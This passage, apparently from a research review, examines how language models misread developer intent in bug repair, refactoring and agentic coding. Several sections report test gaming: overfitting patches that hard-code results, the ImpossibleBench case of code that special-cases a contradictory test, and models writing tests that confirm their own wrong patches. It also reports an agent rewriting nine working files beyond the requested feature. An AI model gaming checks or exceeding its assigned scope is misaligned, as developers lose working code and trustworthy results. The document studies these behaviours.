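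About 97 of the hallucinations (16.38%) were overfitting patches, which passed every test but were still wrong. Since 222 of the inspected repairs were correct, roughly 30% of those that passed the tests were wrong. This figure is approximate because the sample could include the same patch more than once. It may also be too high, because Cai and colleagues used the developers' fix as the standard and had no category for undecided cases. For one bug in the Closure compiler, for example, the developers' fix ignores one additional type of expression and GPT-5's patch ignores two, so the patch counts as a hallucination.

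To find out whether better understanding leads to better fixes, the researchers also asked the models to pick out the tests that reveal each bug, predict which lines a failing test executes, and write new tests for the bug. The models generally did better on these tasks for the bugs they fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.61 at picking out the right tests for bugs it fixed and 0.21 for the others. But easy bugs are probably easier both to understand and to fix, so this doesn't show that better understanding caused the fixes.

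A more informative comparison is between two settings in which the model received the same functions and the same failing tests. In one, it predicted the executed lines before writing the patch, and in the other it wrote the patch first. All three models had higher pass rates when they predicted the executed lines first, by 9.4 points for GPT-5, 11.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.8 for Claude. The prompts differed in other ways and each model answered only once, but this is some evidence that understanding the code helps models repair it.

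However, depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the new tests that accompanied a passing patch were invalid, and 26% to 43% of those that accompanied a failed patch were valid. Nine of the 185 faulty tests that the researchers examined failed on the original program, passed on the model's own patch and failed on the developers' fix. In these nine cases, the test checked for the same wrong behaviour that the patch produced, as in the `check` scenario.

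### Audits of plausible patches

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked for quality. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but the benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers also ran the projects' other tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

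They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to generate a test that passes under one of two patches and fails under the other. It found that 29.6% of the generated patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

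*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a different method, which adds tests to the benchmark. The method first generates tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then creates faulty patches that pass the existing tests and writes more tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about one in five, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

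Some of those patches may have been correct. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers checked all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them, new tests depended on details specific to the developers' patch. They revised or removed those tests but may have missed others. Such tests reject correct patches when a model doesn't guess how the developers wrote their fix. Developers write tests like this too. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the same benchmark and found tests tied to one implementation, as well as tests for requirements that weren't in the issue report.

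Meng and colleagues audited their own system by having two people independently judge 100 patches that had passed every test, 25 from each of four benchmarks. Of these, 78 were judged correct, 12 overfitting and 10 undecidable. The overfitting patches hard-coded a result, weakened the program's logic or handled only the case that a test covered.

The results of the two hand inspections look very different, but Wang and colleagues inspected only patches already known to behave differently from the developers' fix. As shares of all passing patches, their results come to about 11% wrong and 20% undecided, compared with 12% wrong and 10% undecided in the newer audit. The tools, models and benchmarks differ, so the similar error rates may be a coincidence. Still, they suggest that a more capable system can solve many more issues without its accepted patches becoming much more trustworthy.

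### Misreadings and acceptable alternatives

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. Two of the four correct patches in the first audit differed only because the developers had also made an unrelated change, and in the other two cases PatchDiff's test was invalid.

Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as the SymPy patch did. These are the most plausible cases of misread intent, since the model may have missed that the developers wanted to keep the old behaviour. Six others failed on inputs that the issue report clearly covered, three contained unnecessary changes, such as a duplicated line, and two had coding errors. So misread intent could explain up to 11 of the 77 differences, or 14%, plus an unknown share of the 51 undecided ones.

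Those 51 cases are the main obstacle to an estimate. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark's issue reports as underspecified, and Meng and colleagues explain their undecidable cases in the same way, saying that the patch differs from the developers' fix in a respect that neither the report nor the tests settle. If two people who can see the developers' fix can't tell which behaviour is right, it makes little sense to say that the model misread the intent, because it was guessing at something nobody had recorded. Some repair systems therefore write out competing interpretations of the intent before they produce a patch.

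The generated patches changed too much more often than too little. In 27.3% of the 77 cases, the patch changed behaviour that the developers had left alone, and in 5.2% it omitted a change they had made. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, found a similar pattern in the size of edits. They asked GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 to fix 567 faulty contest submissions with as few changes as possible, and compared the results with the programmers' own later corrections. The models tended to change more lines than the programmers had, and sometimes wrote a new solution. They also solved more problems when they could start from scratch. Rewriting may be the easiest way for a model to produce a correct program, but the user also wanted a small change, and the prompt stated this explicitly, so missing information does not explain why the models ignored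 it.

### When the tests contradict the specification

Repair systems usually count a fix as successful if it passes the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. No solution can satisfy both, so the benchmark counts passing the altered tests as cheating.

Suppose the specification requires `check` to detect odd numbers, but an altered test passes only if `check(4)` returns True. A model whose code passes this test may have overlooked the contradiction. It may have noticed the contradiction and decided that the test was the better guide to what the developer wanted, which would be a sensible guess in a project with outdated documentation. Or it may have understood that the developer wanted to detect odd numbers and written code to pass the test anyway, which is the only one of the three cases where it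 deliberately disregarded the developer's intent.

The patch itself offers some evidence. If the model writes `return n % 2 == 0`, it has applied the test's rule to every number, as a programmer who trusted the test would. If it writes a function that detects odd numbers but makes an exception for 4, it has followed the specification everywhere except on the tested input, which is hard to explain unless the model recognised both requirements.

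If the instructions give the specification priority over the test, a model has less reason to treat the test as its guide. If they allow it to stop and report a contradiction, it has an honest alternative to passing. Even then, a model may not notice the conflict, so a high pass rate on impossible tasks doesn't show how often models correctly identified what the developer wanted.

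## Studies of refactoring

Unlike a repair, a refactoring should preserve all of a program's behaviour while improving a quality the developer cares about, such as readability, speed or ease of modification. A model can therefore misread the developer's intent about which behaviour has to stay or which quality to improve.

### Two ways to miss the intent

This invented function calculates how many pages a list of search results fills:

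```python
def page_count(items, size):
    if items == 0:
        return 1
    return (items + size - 1) // size
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. Adding `size - 1` first makes the result round up, so 11 items at 5 per page fill 3 pages. An empty list gets one page. Suppose the rest of the program relies on this to show "Page 1 of 1" when a search finds nothing, even though it looks like a mistake.

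Suppose a developer asks a model to simplify a function. If the model deletes the special case for empty searches, the function is shorter, but an empty search now shows "Page 1 of 0". A test with 11 items would not catch this because it passes with or without the special case. If the model only renames `items` to `item_count`, the behaviour stays the same but the function is no simpler.

Replacing the whole body with `return max(1, (items + size - 1) // size)` satisfies both intents. The result can still differ from the original's if `items` is negative, but this matters only if some caller passes a negative count. Judging whether a refactoring preserves behaviour therefore requires knowing which inputs matter.

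### What the systematic review counted

*Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 peer-reviewed studies and identified three main difficulties. Models produced erroneous code in 25 of the studies and struggled with complex tasks in 22. In 17, they misunderstood what the developer wanted or failed to detect code that needed refactoring.

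The last category combines misunderstanding what a developer wants with failing to recognise problematic code, which can happen even when a model knows exactly what the developer wants. In one of the studies it covers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each recognised problematic code only half the time. The 34% is the share of studies that reported a difficulty, so it doesn't measure how often models misread a request.

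As evidence of misunderstanding, the review states that unstructured prompts took an average of 13.58 conversational turns to reach a satisfactory result. The figure comes from *ChatGPT for Code Refactoring* (AlOmar, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which has three authors in common with the review. The study analysed 715 refactoring interactions from ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly on GitHub.

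The mean of 13.58 turns is misleading, because the median for these conversations was 3 and three quarters of them had fewer than ten. The study also reports a maximum of 11, which is impossible with that mean. Its figures for prompt and response length have the same problem, so the maxima may exclude outliers, as box plots often do. If so, a few very long conversations raised the mean.

AlOmar and colleagues counted turns but did not classify the reason for each one. A developer might write again because ChatGPT misread the request, because the code had a bug, or because they thought of a further improvement after seeing the first result.

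The researchers also wrote a prompt template in which the developer states the context, constraints and purpose of the refactoring, and which lets the model ask questions. The template reduced the average to 1.45 turns on the same code. But the researchers knew the desired result from the start, because they were trying to reproduce refactorings that the developers had already arrived at. The developers may not have known it when they began.

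The study contains some direct signs of misreading. When the researchers sorted ChatGPT's apologies by cause, one group was for misinterpreting the developer's code or intent. In one conversation, a developer had to prompt ChatGPT 11 times while it repeatedly apologised for misunderstandings and oversights. However, the study doesn't report how common each kind of apology was, and an apology mainly shows that the developer objected. In another conversation, ChatGPT apologised for rebuilding a feature that an existing component already provided. It may have misjudged what the developer wanted or overlooked the component.

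The review also cites *Analyzing Developer-ChatGPT Conversations for Software Refactoring* (Chavan, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that ChatGPT often assumes which qualities to improve. According to its abstract, that study used topic modelling, keyword filters and comparisons of code before and after refactoring. These methods can show which qualities ChatGPT mentioned or changed, but not whether the developer wanted different ones.

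Vague requests make some assumptions unavoidable. In *How to Refactor this Code?* (2024), 41.9% of developers pasted code and described how to fix it, 18.3% added some other description or instruction, and 2.3% pasted the code alone. A model that receives only code has to choose a quality to improve. If it chooses readability when the developer wanted speed, it guessed wrong because the request was underspecified.

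### How often refactorings change behaviour

Researchers can measure changes in behaviour more directly than misread requests, because the original program provides the expected results. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to refactor 364 Python programs from three public collections. Each model received every program twice, once to simplify it and once to make it faster. Both prompts told the model to return the program unchanged if it couldn't make the improvement safely.

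Differential fuzzing compares two versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs. The researchers used it as follows:

1. Establish which inputs are valid, such as a list of positive numbers. GPT-4 had proposed these constraints in earlier work, and people had checked them.
2. Generate 2,000 valid inputs for a single function, or 1,000 for a complete program.
3. Run the original and the refactored version on each input.
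4. Count the refactoring as non-equivalent if even one output differs.

The share of non-equivalent refactorings ranged from 18.6% for GPT-4o to 35.1% for Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model. Simplification and optimisation each changed behaviour in roughly 26% of cases, although simplification usually requires less restructuring. The table shows the results by collection, pooled across all six models.

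| Collection | Tests per program | Refactorings compared | Changed behaviour | Share of these that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 22.1% | 20.7% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 32.1% | 22.4% |

The existing tests missed about a fifth of the changes in behaviour. APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share, perhaps because many of them exercise the same parts of a program.

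The true rate of broken refactorings was probably higher. Dristi and Dwyer excluded 830 of the 4,368 refactorings because they didn't compile or took too long to run, and a refactoring that doesn't compile is broken. Programs that a model returned unchanged also counted as equivalent, which lowers the rate even though the model refactored nothing. Fuzzing tries only a finite number of inputs, so it can't prove that two programs are equivalent, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

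However, these short programs have no callers, so nobody can say whether a developer would have cared about each difference. The models are also much less capable than the best current ones. The older studies in the review don't establish the rate either, because they measure success in different ways. One reports that ChatGPT preserved behaviour with 96.8% accuracy on 40 short files, while in another only 28.8% of the loops ChatGPT refactored compiled.

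Developers don't always catch what the tests miss. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) found that developers had to remove parts of ChatGPT's refactorings that introduced bugs or new behaviour. But *Understanding How Developers Use LLMGenerated Refactoring Suggestions* examined GitHub commits linked to ChatGPT conversations and found that most developers used the suggestions without modification. The suggestions may have been good, or the developers may not have examined them closely.

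### Preserving behaviour without making the improvement

A model that returns its input unchanged passes any equivalence test, so some benchmarks also check whether the refactoring took place. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) collects 1,099 refactorings by Java developers and validates them by compiling the code, running the tests and using tools that recognise specific refactorings.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) applies a similar principle to a much larger task, moving an entire project from one set of technologies to another. An audit first determines whether the migration happened. The benchmark then compares the new system's behaviour with recordings of the original, using 130,118 checks across 20 projects. Finally, six coding agents spend an hour each looking for remaining differences, and a difference counts only if an agent can demonstrate it by running code.

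Eight frontier models made 520 attempts, and only 28 (5.4%) passed all three stages. In most attempts, the agent tried the migration and broke something, but in a few it preserved behaviour by skipping the migration. The instruction to migrate left little room for ambiguity, so these few cases are poor evidence of misread intent. The low pass rate partly reflects a very strict standard, but it also shows that current models still struggle to preserve behaviour during large changes.

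An agent can more easily misjudge which quality the developer wants when the request is vague. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), when an agent was told to "improve maintainability", renaming variables made up 41–57% of its refactoring operations, and only 31–47% of runs improved the study's measure of code quality. When a tool pointed out specific problems, such as an overly complex condition, and their locations, the agent made more structural changes. Splitting code out into new methods became its most common operation in Java and second most common in Python.

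The agent could therefore restructure code but hadn't inferred that the researchers wanted it to. Renaming is still a reasonable interpretation of "improve maintainability", since clear names make code easier to maintain. The specific targets also led to structural changes, which broke behaviour more often. An agent that guesses cautiously about which quality to improve may preserve behaviour better.

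### What coding agents change

Agents appear to interpret maintainability similarly in real projects. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits, or recorded sets of changes, that agents made to Java code in 1,613 open-source projects. OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of them. A detection tool found 51,412 individual refactorings in the commits. The researchers classified a commit as intentional refactoring if it contained at least one of these and its message matched a list of keywords, and 3,907 commits (26.1%) met both conditions.

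That share may be too high. The keywords include words beginning with "fix", "add" and "chang", so a commit labelled "Fix login error" would qualify if the agent had also renamed a variable. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each commit by purpose, and it classified 446 of the 3,907 as bug fixes. A bug fix is meant to change behaviour, so a before-and-after comparison of those commits couldn't treat every difference as an error.

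Among the remaining commits, the main purpose was maintainability in 52.5% and readability in 28.1%. Only 1.1% were mainly meant to remove duplicated code. The most common operations were renaming variables (7.6%) and changing their types (6.8%). Classes became somewhat smaller after some kinds of refactoring, but the median change in the number of known design problems was zero.

The classifier used the pull request's title, the commit message and the types of refactoring. These record the stated purpose of a change, and an agent may have written the title and message. If a developer asked for less duplication and the agent renamed variables "for maintainability", the commit would be classified under maintainability and the classification wouldn't show the misreading. Horikawa and colleagues also didn't assess whether the refactorings were correct.

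Whether developers merge a refactoring is a poor measure of whether it did what they wanted. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 322 of 438 agent refactorings (73.5%), including some that introduced new quality or security warnings. They closed 84 without merging them, often without recording a reason.

Agents also refactor code when nobody has asked them to. In the Java commits, 36.6% of the refactorings were in commits that didn't meet the test for intentional refactoring. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) describes agents doing this while fixing reported issues. Sometimes an agent adds a parameter to a Java method that a subclass, a more specialised version of the class, is supposed to override with its own version. Their parameters then no longer match, so the override stops working. Refactoring the method may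 reflect a wrong guess about how much the developer wanted changed, but breaking the override is a mistake about how the code works.

### Misreading or coding error

Some broken refactorings clearly don't come from wrong guesses about intent, because no plausible reading of a developer's request calls for code that doesn't compile. *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) lists compilation errors in code from GPT-4o-mini, many of them references to nonexistent variables or duplicate definitions.

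*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025) describes a harder case. A checking tool had warned that a method never used one of its parameters. The model changed the method to use that parameter instead of removing it. This cleared the warning but changed the method's behaviour. The tests still passed, possibly because the parameter was always blank in practice. The model may have inferred that the developer had forgotten to use the parameter, which does happen, or it may have removed the warning without accounting for what else would change.

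The same uncertainty applies to `page_count`. A model might delete the special case because it misreads the developer's intent and infers that an empty list should have no pages. It might also delete it because of a coding error, wrongly calculating that the last line already returns 1 for an empty list. Both mistakes produce the same program, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them.

The model's explanation might help, but Dristi and Dwyer instructed the models not to give one. Researchers could instead ask the model, before the refactoring, what `page_count(0, 5)` returns and whether the refactored version should return the same value. A wrong answer to the first question would indicate that the model misunderstood the code. If it correctly answered 1 but said the new version should return 0, it would have misunderstood the developer's intent.

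Even that test wouldn't work where the task leaves the intent open. *CodeTaste* (2026) includes tasks with the actionable details removed from the refactoring request, and its planning prompt requires the agent to make all the design choices without asking for clarification, so an unexpected choice isn't necessarily a misreading.

### New names and moved comments

A refactoring can preserve behaviour and still mislead the next model. Suppose an agent renames `page_count` to `pages_needed` and changes nothing else. Tests of the renaming would pass, but the new name suggests that an empty list needs no pages. As in the `check` scenario, a model may then write a test that expects 0, and a repair tool may delete the special case for empty lists to make that test pass.

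Moving a comment can have the same effect. Suppose a function has a comment stating that the result is always at least 1. If a model moves the arithmetic and the comment into a helper function that returns 0 for an empty list, the comment becomes false. Deleting a comment removes evidence of intent. According to *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), an earlier study of short Python programs found that a model had removed some comments during refactoring and translated others.

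Agents have many opportunities to introduce misleading names. In the intentional refactoring commits that Horikawa and colleagues studied, about 22% of the operations renamed a variable, attribute, parameter or method. They didn't judge whether the new names were accurate, and none of these refactoring studies measured how the names affected a later model. In the experiments showing that false names can mislead models, researchers chose the names for that purpose. Names that agents choose while trying to be helpful may usually be improvements. Researchers could test this by giving a second model the same code with the old names and with the agent's names, and comparing its errors.

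## Coding agents: outdated instructions and mistaken beliefs about the task

A coding agent can open files and run programs, so it has more chances than a model answering a single prompt to discover that a description of the code is false. This is one reason Abdelsalam and colleagues were cautious about extending their results to agents. In experiments with instruction files, agents often discovered that the file contradicted the code. They then had to decide which was better evidence of what the developer wanted, and they usually chose the file.

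### Instruction files that contradict the code

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. In some, the file prescribed `print()` for reporting progress, while the modules used Python's logging library. Each project had three to eight working modules, a passing test suite and a request for a new feature. The request described only what the feature should do, but adding it required four or five choices on which the file and the code conflicted. The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions, so in other projects the file prescribed logging and the code used `print()`. A model's own preference for one convention therefore can't explain the results.

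Two agents worked on every project: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. In half of the 320 runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever documentation and code disagreed and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

| Result | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex CLI, without the sentence | Codex CLI, with it |
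|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices matched the instruction file. The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. It noticed the conflict between the file and the code in nearly every run, but treated the code as wrong. In one reply, it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md".

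Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In a quarter of its runs, it rewrote working modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The original tests failed after 17 of these 20 rewrites. In one project, it replaced the enumeration `Column` (a fixed set of named values) with text constants, so the original tests could no longer import it.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference for written rules. The researchers gave agents a series of small programming tasks in a workspace that contained a document with ten engineering rules and code that broke some of them. In 39 trials with four combinations of model and agent software, the agents followed the document on every contested decision.

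To rule out that the agents had simply written sensible code that happened to match the document, the researchers swapped the practices, so that the document required the worse one and the code used the better one. The agents still followed the document. For example, they stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code counted whole cents.

The researchers also compared three conditions, with ten trials in each and 3,385 scored decisions in total. In all three, the existing code showed the better practice.

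| Written standard | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Demands the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than keeping it. The middle row also shows that these agents took little guidance from good code, even when no document contradicted it. If agents give code so little weight, even a document with little authority can override it.

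The added sentence worked, which fits Xu and Wu's explanation that models rank instructions above tool output, because the sentence was also an instruction. But an agent that follows the most explicit statement of what the user wants would behave the same way.

The experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues complicates the explanation, because their standard was an ordinary file in the workspace. The agents presumably read it with the same tools as the code, yet they still followed it over the code. However, the tasks seem to have directed the agents to the document, which would have given it authority in another way. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of authority from the effects of reading order or a preference for prose over code. Researchers could test the effect of authority by putting an identically worded rule in the instruction file for some runs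 and in a file that the agent merely comes across for others.

### Whether following the file is a misreading

Xu and Wu call their instruction files stale, but this is an assumption, because they wrote both the files and the code. A team that decides to replace `print()` with logging might write the new rule first and convert the old modules later. Until the team converted them, its project would look like the ones in the experiment where the file prescribed logging and the code used `print()`. An agent that followed the file in that project would be right about what the team wanted.

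The projects contained little evidence of which source was newer. The 90.1% figure therefore measures how often agents follow one source over the other when the two disagree, not how often they misread intent. Following the rule would be a misreading if the team had abandoned it, but not if the team hadn't finished applying it.

The experiment shows that the agents could detect the contradictions. Claude Code reported them with or without the additional sentence. Codex CLI reported them in all 80 runs when the sentence asked it to, so it may also have noticed them in the runs where it didn't report them. Claude Code's behaviour is also defensible when nobody is available to answer a question, since it followed an explicit instruction and told the developer about the conflict.

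Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to defend. Even if the team wanted the convention in the file, a request for one feature hardly implies permission to convert nine other files, so converting them would be a wrong guess about how much the developer wanted changed. The failed tests are weaker evidence of a mistake, because a team that wanted to replace `Column` would have had to change its tests too.

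Both the diagnosis and the remedy assume that the file is outdated and the code is right. In a project where the file is right and the code is behind, an agent following the added sentence would keep writing `print()`. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which they had designated the file as outdated. Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices matched the file, and with it, 91.4% matched the code. If agents behaved the same way whichever source was right, adding the sentence would increase the number of correct choices only if the file was the outdated source in more than about half of the conflicts. Asking for a list of inconsistencies is useful in either case, because it lets the developer correct a wrong choice.

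### Outdated instructions from real projects

*When Instruction Files Go Stale*, by Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, examines three real instruction files, each with a line that was correct until somebody moved the code. The file for pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gives a test command for a folder that no longer exists. In the file for aghub, a Rust project, the procedure for adding a component puts the new code in a former folder. The file for cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, gives the old location of an interface. Each project's maintainers had edited the file at least twice since the move without correcting the line.

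The researchers created 22 repair tasks by inserting small bugs that the projects' own tests could detect. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, attempted each task with the outdated line, with a corrected line and with the line removed, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent executed, read or wrote something at the old path.

| Project | Outdated line | Line left outdated | Line corrected | Line removed |
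|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow | test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub | procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog | code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line and in 240 of 244 with the corrected one, so checking only the final patches would have shown no harm.

One of the pyflow runs shows what such an evaluation misses. The instruction file gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests, but in July 2026 those tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds`. The researchers reversed a condition in the code, which made one test fail, and Sonnet worked on the bug as follows:

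1. It searched for the fault, read the function and corrected the condition.
2. It ran the documented test command and passed the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last lines.
3. The testing program, pytest, couldn't find the folder. It ran no tests and ended with an error.
4. The shell reported the status of `tail`, which had worked, so Claude Code recorded the whole call as successful.
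5. The printed text did show that no tests had run. Sonnet tried twice more before it managed to check its fix.

With the corrected line, one call was enough to check the same fix. In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the outdated line, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code never flagged this as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, a call that ran no tests was the first check of the finished repair. An agent that looked only at the reported status would have submitted untested code believing it was tested.

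The outdated command added only about two tool calls per pyflow run for Sonnet, which used about 7.8 with it and 5.8 with the corrected command. The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory. Haiku's runs varied too much for them to detect a difference.

The agents correctly inferred that the pyflow developers wanted the tests to pass, but the file gave an outdated location for them. The agents could check whether a folder existed, whereas nothing in Xu and Wu's projects could show whether the team still wanted `print()`. This difference probably explains why 130 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path went on to reach the current one, after a median of two further calls.

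The tasks explain most of the difference between the three projects. Every pyflow repair ended with a test run, so nearly every run used the test command. None of the cog tasks needed the file that had moved, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, the results depended on the wording of the bug report. When the report said only that some component descriptions behaved wrongly, 39 of 40 runs went to the old folder. When it named the faulty function, Haiku went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. Sonnet did this even though the report gave the function's current location, so in those runs it followed an outdated general instruction over correct information about the task.

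The agents' final replies identified the outdated path in only 21 of the 133 runs. Sonnet mentioned it in 17 of the 20 pyflow runs in which the bug report named the function, but in none of the 20 with a vaguer report. When the report named the function, Sonnet usually met the error while checking its repair. With the vaguer report, it met the error earlier, while reproducing the bug, and had apparently dealt with the problem and moved on by the end.

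No reply suggested correcting the line, and no run edited an instruction file. This too could be a reasonable reading of intent, because the user had asked for a bug fix. Haiku sometimes pointed out other outdated parts of the aghub file and said it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. But the next session loads the same file and can run into the same missing folder. This error persists without producing a wrong patch, whereas the one in the `check` scenario changed the code.

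Tracing the problem from the agent's own account would also be difficult, because agents cited the instruction file before first using an old path in only 2 of the 133 runs.

Deleting the line was less effective than correcting it. In 20 aghub runs without the line, the agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Without a test command, Sonnet needed as many calls to repair pyflow as it did with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mehtiyev and colleagues caution that with only three cases, they can't separate the effect of the kind of instruction from that of the project and its tasks. The bugs were small, and both models came from one company.

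### False claims in an agent's reasoning

An agent can form a mistaken belief without any outdated document. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked what agents wrote about the task and the code while they worked. They ran four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen, on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Developers of commercial models usually hide the full reasoning, so the study left those models out. It produced 400 trajectories, which the researchers analysed in four steps:

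1. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, extracted every claim that evidence could confirm or refute, such as a statement about what a function returns. It found 76,537 claims, or about 191 per trajectory.
2. An agent running the same model looked for evidence in the task statement, the original code and library documentation. It judged each claim supported, refuted or unresolved, without seeing the patch or the test results.
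3. For each of the 188 patches that failed, the researchers wrote corrections that made it pass. They then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims without which it might have avoided a defect, and called these key faulty claims.
4. They replayed each of these trajectories to the point just before submission, sent the agent a message correcting one key claim, and checked whether it repaired the defect linked to that claim.

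The checking agent refuted 11.2% of the claims. People confirmed 86.3% of a sample of these judgments, so the researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of all claims were false. The table gives the rates by subject, without that adjustment.

| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Refuted | Share of the 182 key faulty claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the existing code does | 43.9% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
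| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| Whether a proposed fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 27.5% |
| Where the existing code falls short | 2.3% | at least 10.2% | 1.1% |

Claims about requirements were wrong less than half as often as claims about existing code. One reason is that SWE-bench Pro's task statements describe the required behaviour in detail, so an agent can often take a requirement straight from them. To learn what existing code does, the agent has to trace code it may have only partly read.

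Most errors about code concerned functions and files that existed. For example, one task required Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, to reject invalid settings for Redis, a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly identified the requirement but was wrong about how the code worked. It wrote a `validate` method and claimed that Flipt would call it automatically because of its name. Flipt calls such methods only for its top-level settings, so the new check never ran.

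A false claim about a requirement led to a security hole in NodeBB, a program for running online forums. The task was to reserve certain tags for privileged users. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash considered whether the comparison with the reserved tags should be case-sensitive, decided "Probably exact", and wrote the patch accordingly. Suppose `locked` is a reserved tag:

1. An ordinary user enters `LOCKED`.
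2. The patch compares this with the reserved tag, finds no exact match and allows it.
3. NodeBB's existing code converts the tag to lower case before storing it.
4. The user has now created the reserved tag `locked`.

Wang and colleagues correctly classify this as a mistake about the requirement, but it came from a gap in the agent's information about the code. The agent had the purpose of the restriction right but was missing the fact that NodeBB stores every tag in lower case. With that fact, it could have worked out that an exact comparison would defeat the restriction. The categories describe what a claim is about rather than why the model got it wrong, so the boundary between misreading intent and misreading code is less sharp than it appears in the table.

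When the researchers corrected this claim, the agent fixed the defect, but the benchmark's tests didn't cover it, so the score stayed the same. Across 182 replays, correcting a key claim led the agent to repair the linked defect in 162 (89.0%), but the revised patch passed all the tests in only 21 (11.5%). The patch often had other defects.

### How much the false claims explain

For 127 of the 188 failed patches (67.6%), the agent's reasoning contained at least one key faulty claim. Wang and colleagues interpret the successful replays as confirmation that these claims caused the defects. The agents' revisions were small and focused, with a median of 13 changed lines, which supports that view.

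However, a message explaining what is wrong just before submission also works as a bug report, so an agent might repair the defect after reading it even if the false claim played no part in producing the patch. Replaying the trajectory from the moment the claim first appeared would test the claim's effect more directly, but the researchers avoided this because the resulting patch could differ too much from the original to compare. They also searched for key claims after working out what was wrong with each patch, which makes a plausible link easier to find. And written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined a model's output, as the experiments with false comments showed.

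False claims are also too common to identify a bad patch by themselves, appearing in 96.7% of the successful trajectories. In the failed ones, only about one false claim in 26 was key. Many false claims concerned code that the patch didn't depend on, and agents corrected others as they worked. For example, Qwen3.8-27B wrongly assumed that a library would treat version 5.4 as equal to version 5.4.0, then corrected this when its own check failed.

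Running code could correct that belief because it could reveal how the library behaved. It could also have exposed the NodeBB mistake, but only if the agent had thought to enter a tag in capitals. When a requirement isn't reflected in the code or the tests, the agent may have nothing it can run to check it.

Mistakes about requirements were relatively uncommon but especially harmful. They made up roughly 16% of all false claims, based on the rates in the table, but a third of the key ones. By the same calculation, a false claim about a requirement was about three times as likely to be key as one about existing code. These figures are approximate because the overall shares include successful trajectories, while the key claims come only from failed ones. A wrong belief about the goal is more likely to affect the patch than a wrong belief about one function.

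These results support part of Abdelsalam and colleagues' argument about agents. Mistaken beliefs do seem to pass from an agent's reasoning into plausible-looking patches. But when the task statement is detailed, most of those beliefs concern the code, not the developer's intent. The 61 key claims about requirements can account for at most 61 of the 188 failed patches (32%), and fewer if some patches had more than one such claim.

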